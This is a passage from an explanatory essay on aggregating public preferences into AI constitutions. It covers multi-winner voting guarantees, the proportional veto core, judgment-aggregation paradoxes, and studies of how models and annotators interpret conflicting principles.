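Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part in the original survey. Participants ranked three new or existing responses to each of up to 20 prompts. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's ranking on about 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version. The researchers computed the group's ranking by Borda count, which averages each response's position, so this comparison tested how well the criteria predict the results of one particular voting rule.

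The two versions performed almost identically, so dropping the conflicting criteria seems to have done little harm. But the test wasn't designed to detect such harm. All three responses were the crowd's original favourite or rewrites of it, so they may have differed little on the points that divided people.

Both CoVal-core and Collective Constitutional AI need people to check the merging, which becomes harder with more participants. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes an automated method for much larger groups. A language model rewrites people's reasons and values as candidate principles, then summarises the most central ones in each cluster of similar ideas. But a principle can be typical of its cluster without wide support, so a developer would still need a vote to learn how many people accept it.

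### A constitution as a committee

None of these processes guarantees anything to a group of a given size. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) criticize Collective Constitutional AI on this ground and suggest treating the choice of a constitution as multi-winner voting, in which voters elect a committee of fixed size. The principles are the candidates, and the elected committee is the constitution.

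Picking the principles with the most approvals can leave a large minority unrepresented, as *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (2026) notes for committees in general. Suppose 100 people are choosing ten principles, and 60 approve one set of ten while the other 40 approve a different ten. Counting approvals selects the majority's ten. Group-aware consensus with these two groups gives every principle a score of zero.

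Proportional Approval Voting, or PAV, would choose six principles from the majority's set and four from the minority's. For each voter, it gives a constitution one point for the first principle the voter approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, then selects the constitution with the highest total. Because each further principle adds less, PAV tends to favour people who have few of their approved principles in the constitution so far. If there were also ten principles that all 100 people approved, PAV would choose those instead.

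Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, define two guarantees for n voters and k places:

- Justified representation: if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve someone on the committee.
- Extended justified representation: if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ members of the committee.

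PAV provably meets both guarantees. In the example, the forty people form a large enough group for ℓ = 4, so at least one of them must approve four of the ten principles. PAV also guarantees that members of such a group approve at least ℓ − 1 winners on average, which is three here. A faster approximation of PAV does not meet even the weaker guarantee.

For a document like the Public constitution, with 1,002 people and 75 principles, justified representation would require only that any group of 14 people who agree on a principle include at least one who approves of something in the document. Nearly everyone approves of honesty or kindness, so almost any sensible constitution would pass. The extended guarantee is stronger, but widely accepted principles count towards it too, so it may not protect the principles that matter most to a minority.

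When PAV includes principles from opposing groups, those principles may conflict. Committee members can negotiate with each other, but with a constitution, the model has to make the trade-off. If training draws on one principle at a time from a constitution split 60–40 between majority and minority principles, it would apply the majority's in 60% of cases and the minority's in 40%. This resembles random dictatorship and has the same danger when one group's principle permits serious harm.

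These guarantees also assume that every voter has said whether they approve of each candidate, but a typical Polis participant voted on about one statement in seven. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) therefore studies approximate guarantees for an algorithm that questions voters one after another and uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Bachmann and colleagues don't choose or test a particular rule for constitutions.

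### Common ground among unlimited alternatives

A language model can keep writing new statements, so a vote on a fixed list may leave out the one people would accept most readily. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for a single statement that does well against everything a model could write.

Their standard is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The larger a group is, the fewer alternatives its members have to agree on to block a statement. If a group contains a share t of the voters, it can block a statement when all its members prefer more than

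1 − t + ε

of the alternatives to it. With ε = 0, a group of 30% needs to agree on more than 70% of the alternatives. The core contains every statement that no group can block, and a larger ε makes blocking harder.

For the five annotators in the running example, with each response counting equally and ε = 0, the core contains a, b and c, the same three responses that the intersection rule leaves unbeaten. All five together can block d. The three annotators who prefer a to b could block b only if they all preferred more than 40% of the responses to it, and a makes up only 25%.

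Chooi and colleagues find a statement in the core with a simple procedure:

1. Have a language model generate a large set of statements.
2. Pick a voter at random and remove that voter's least favourite statement.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement remains.

They prove that, with any chosen level of confidence, the last statement is in the core for the whole population. The number of statements and answers needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², regardless of the population's size, and no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

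Unlike group-aware consensus, this guarantee covers every possible group of voters, so it doesn't depend on clustering. But with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many answers. The first voters would have to find their least favourite among thousands of statements. Using only pairwise comparisons would require about 58 million. Yet 30 generated statements would already have a 95% chance of including one from the core, so the difficulty is identifying it.

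The method also assumes that everyone can rank all the statements. Annotator 4 ranks b below a but finds c incomparable with both, so they couldn't say which of the three is worst. The procedure would need an extra rule for such gaps.

### Testing the common-ground method

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on six political topics with voters that a language model simulated from written profiles. They gave each method 20 voters and 20 statements from a population of 100 voters and 100 statements. They then calculated the smallest ε at which the chosen statement was in the core for the full population, so a lower value is better. The table gives averages for statements about abortion.

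| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that picks from the sample's core | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Language model given the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Language model given the 20 voters' profiles | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

With mixed voters, Borda count scored 0.008 and plurality scored 0.087, which is worse than choosing at random. The Schulze method, a majority-based rule, scored 0.011. The Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find agreement, uses the Schulze method to choose among its drafts.

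The poor results with conservative voters show a risk for developers who ask a language model to summarise public opinion without a vote. Given only the statements, the model produced a summary that did worse than a random choice. Describing the voters to the model helped, but the result was still far worse than the core-based rule's.

The comparison favors the core-based rule because the researchers judged every method by closeness to the core. A language model also wrote the statements and supplied the voters' rankings, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would accept the chosen statements. The researchers found the same order among the voting rules on existing datasets of real preferences, but they didn't test the step of sampling a few voters and statements there.

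The guarantee also depends on how often the language model generates each kind of statement. Suppose 30% of people dislike a proposed rule and all prefer a certain type of alternative. They can block the rule if the model writes that type 75% of the time, but not if it writes it only half the time, unless they also agree on enough other alternatives. Chooi and colleagues say that voters should find the mix of statements broadly acceptable. Otherwise, whoever chooses the model and its prompt decides how much power each group has to block a rule.

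## Do agreed principles settle the cases people dispute?

Most people would agree that an AI model should be helpful, honest and careful not to cause harm, but they may still disagree about what it should do when a user asks how to get past the passcode on a dead parent's phone.

Part of the reason is that principles are general, so judges applying the same text can disagree about what it requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. In one case, a parent had asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the response complied because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement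 to be factual.

Principles also conflict. The Spec told models to assume users have good intentions and to avoid helping with harm. If a risky request might come from a genuine researcher, a model can't follow both instructions.

People order principles differently. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Someone who puts accuracy first may want the model to list serious illnesses, while someone who puts reducing anxiety first may want it to reassure the user.

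### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose three people agree on a rule for the phone request: the model should answer if the information is lawful to give and its benefit outweighs its harm, and otherwise refuse.

| | Lawful? | Benefit outweighs harm? | Answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

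Each person applies the rule correctly, but the majority's three verdicts are inconsistent with it, because a majority accepts each condition while only the first person accepts both.

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes the same pattern in a court. Two of three judges find that there was a contract, and two find that the defendant would have breached it, but only one finds both, so two rule for the defendant. Legal scholars' work on such cases led to the study of judgment aggregation, which combines people's yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions and which Slavkovik describes as a generalisation of voting. In the running example, two of annotators 1, 2 and 3 put a over b, and two put b over c, but only annotator 1 puts a over c. Transitivity connects these three comparisons as the rule connects the three questions in the table.

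Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give complete and consistent answers to questions connected in this way if it

- allows every consistent combination of individual answers,
- treats people equally, and
- decides every question by the same standard, using only the votes on that question.

Requiring unanimity avoids contradictions by leaving questions open, as it does with rankings, and here it would leave all three open. A high threshold also helps when there are few conditions. If more than 75% of people accept each of two conditions, more than half must accept both. With ten conditions, each would need more than 95% acceptance to guarantee that more than half accept all ten.

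The model therefore answers if the developer has the three people vote on the conditions, and refuses if they vote on the request. Collective Constitutional AI asked people about principles, while ordinary preference training asks them about responses. Voting on conditions gives the developer reasons that also apply to the next request, but it can produce an answer that most people oppose. Voting this way also tempts the second person to deny that the information is lawful, because that would make the model refuse.

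### What unranked principles leave open

A constitution that doesn't prioritise its principles works like the intersection rule, with principles in place of annotators. If each principle ranks responses consistently, the result is a quasi-ordering. For the phone request, helpfulness favours giving instructions and caution favours refusing, so the constitution leaves the two responses incomparable.

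When principles conflict over a pair of responses, training still settles which one is preferred. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the original version of constitutional AI, a model compares two responses using one principle drawn at random. The numbers of principles on each side therefore act as weights, even if the drafters never intended this. If the developer instead shows the model the whole list, the model determines how much weight each principle gets.

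Even a single principle can leave room for dispute. He et al. took 56 rules from an earlier Claude constitution and had five language models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 rules, the judgments were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of the rules, including one about wanting only what benefits humanity, they differed in more than 85%.

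Unanimity is a strict test, since five independent judges who each gave the common answer 87% of the time would fail it half the time. Many of the conversations probably also had little to do with humanity's benefit, so the models may have disagreed about whether the rule applied. But constitutional training doesn't normally check whether a rule applies, so the same confusion can affect its labels.

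### How annotators and models use their discretion

Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles leave the decision to annotators. They had GPT-4o judge which of two responses, if either, was favoured by each of the 21 statements that started the Collective Constitutional AI vote. People had already labelled the response pairs, which came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

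The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, they either all favoured the same response or favoured neither. When they all favoured the same response, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but annotators may have had good reasons that weren't among the 21 principles. They may also have interpreted the principles differently from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's choices between the responses contradicted its own reading of the principles less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices contradicted GPT-4o's reading 9.3% of the time in HH. The human figure therefore partly measures disagreement with GPT-4o.

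To find annotators' priorities, the researchers counted how often each principle won when it conflicted with another, then fitted weights with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. No principle always won, but in HH, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm.

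The data combine many people's judgments, so this doesn't show that individual annotators decided case by case. If 70% of them always put privacy above helpfulness and 30% always did the reverse, privacy would be favored in 70% of conflicts even though nobody's priorities changed from case to case.

The researchers then compared these priorities with those of several models. The table gives the share of pairs of principles that each model ordered differently from the HH annotators. A random order would differ on about half of the pairs.

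| Model | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|
| Two reward models fine-tuned on HH | 14% and 21% |
| GPT-4o | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% |
| Mistral-7B, before and after RLHF | 39% and 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% |
| Llama-3 8B, before and after RLHF | 69% and 71% |

RLHF didn't bring either small model closer to the annotators. But the researchers measured models' priorities by asking them to compare two responses, and a model can write in line with its training yet judge such comparisons badly. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

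### Reproducing people's choices from a list

Another way to test principles is to see whether they predict people's choices. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran constitutional AI in reverse, using a language model to read people's choices between responses and propose principles that might explain them. They kept 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations of three datasets and six model set-ups, then tried to use them to predict choices they had held back.

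The researchers applied the same principles in three ways. In the first, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the second, each principle counted as a vote for one response or as an abstention, and the response with the majority won. In the third, only the most accurate principle that applied to the pair was used. The researchers also tested refined lists, discarding weak principles early and rewriting others using examples where those principles had failed.

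| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle matches people's choices | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Language model and majority vote match each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Guessing would match 50% of choices, but no method could have reached 100%, because people disagree. If 70% of people would pick the same response from each pair, even a perfect list of principles could predict only 70% of individual choices.

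The last row is more worrying for anyone who treats a constitution as a complete rule, because the language model and the majority vote still gave different answers on more than a fifth of pairs with the refined principles. The accuracy figures imply that the language model matched people's choices on about 52% of those pairs, so those choices give almost no reason to prefer one method to the other. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it.

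The result also depends on which model applies the principles. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed about which response it favoured only 72–73% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement between models but not all of it.

### Excluding only what people can't accept

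A developer could use public input only to exclude indefensible responses, rather than to rank every response. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) call this collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. A rule then uses these answers to produce a set of permitted options, which can contain all of them or none, and someone chooses from that set later.

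They give three grounds for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a decisively better option exists. The rule they favour, the approval-weighted veto core, combines the first two. Suppose A people accept an option and S others all find it unacceptable. Those S people can block it if they all prefer more than

1 − S/A

of the options to it. The rule also excludes any option that nobody accepts.

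Dong and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- At least half of the people accept every permitted option. If fewer did, the objectors would outnumber them, S/A would exceed 1, and the objectors could always block the option.
- A group of s people out of n, up to half of them, can exclude as much as s/(n − s) of the options, whatever everyone else says. A fifth of the people can exclude a quarter of the options, and two fifths can exclude two thirds.

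An optional further step compares the remaining options. With this step, if there are any options that everyone accepts, the rule permits only those.

Under the intersection rule, an option that one person strictly prefers to every other option stays unbeaten even if everyone else finds it intolerable, but under collective consent the others can exclude it. A single objector usually can't exclude an option, so collective consent doesn't give everyone a veto. This works because the rule uses each person's threshold for what is tolerable, which rankings don't include. People with stricter thresholds therefore have more power to block options.

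### Ten people and a locked phone

Suppose ten people consider four replies to the phone request. The model could give full instructions, explain in general terms how people bypass passcodes, describe the manufacturer's official process, or refuse.

| People | Ranking, best first | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | instructions, explanation, official route, refusal | all but refusal |
| 1 | instructions, explanation, official route, refusal | instructions, explanation |
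| 3 | official route, refusal, explanation, instructions | official route, refusal |

The approval-weighted veto core gives these results:

| Reply | Accept | Object | Objectors must prefer more than | They all prefer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 7 | 3 | 57% of replies | 75% | excluded |
| Explanation | 7 | 3 | 57% of replies | 50% | permitted |
| Official route | 9 | 1 | 89% of replies | 50% | permitted |
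| Refusal | 3 | 7 | no minimum | 75% | excluded |

Majority rule would choose full instructions, which seven people prefer to everything else. The intersection rule would rank only the official route above refusal, so no option would rank above full instructions. Collective consent excludes full instructions because three people rank them last and find them unacceptable. Those three also object to the general explanation, but less strongly, so collective consent allows it even though it has the same number of supporters as full instructions.

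The optional step would then remove the explanation too. It compares two replies mainly by counting people who accept one but not the other, which favours the official route by three to one. It ignores the preferences of the six people who accept both, all of whom prefer the explanation. A developer who wants to exclude only indefensible replies has good reason to leave this step out.

The result also depends on which replies the model writes. Suppose it adds a reworded refusal that everyone treats like the original. The three objectors now prefer three of the five replies, or 60%, to the explanation. That is enough to block the explanation, even though seven people accept it and only three accept the refusal.

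Incomplete rankings cause a further problem because the definition assumes complete ones. If someone finds a pair incomparable, a developer could count that as no preference, but this can only weaken that person's power to block.

Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 319 prompts from CoVal, the dataset from OpenAI's survey, each with four responses. For 50 prompts, a rule that required only majority acceptance permitted a response that a large enough minority could have blocked. For 52, a rule that protected minorities but didn't require a majority permitted a response that most people rejected. The approval-weighted veto core did neither, as the theorems guarantee. In the median case, its least accepted response had 80% support.

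That support may be overstated. Participants could flag a response as unacceptable but didn't have to, so someone who skipped the question may look the same as someone who consented. The rule can also forbid every option, including refusing to answer, which is awkward for a chatbot.

### Should principles stay unranked?

The best argument for leaving principles unranked is that nobody can foresee every case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers know too little about future facts and their own aims to settle everything in advance, so some discretion is unavoidable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that a constitution favouring judgment over rules should, in principle, work better in new circumstances. A fixed order would also be crude, because privacy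 may matter more than helpfulness when someone asks for a stranger's address but less when a paramedic needs a patient's medical history.

Unranked principles also make wider agreement possible. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree deeply can still write a constitution by agreeing on abstractions such as freedom of speech. Ten principles have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a developer who asked people to agree on one order would probably end up without a constitution.

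Some of this agreement may be an illusion. He and colleagues note that vague laws attract support because each drafter can assume their own preferred meaning. Courts later have to choose a meaning, but they do so in public, with written reasons, precedents and appeals. AI training has no comparable safeguards. A developer chooses the model that applies the principles, and that choice can decide disputes that the public never voted on. The model can then repeat the same decision in millions of conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that when principles conflicted, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency.

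Developers can reduce this hidden discretion without ranking every principle. He et al. found that telling models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, generally made their judgments more consistent, though the best instruction depended on the rule. Someone still has to choose the instruction, and the public could reject an interpretation even if models apply it consistently.

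Developers could also publish decisions on particular cases. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people often agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it. In the three-person example, the second and third people both want the model to refuse, although each rejects the other's reason. Publishing the decision to refuse would record what they agree on and give the first person a specific decision to challenge.
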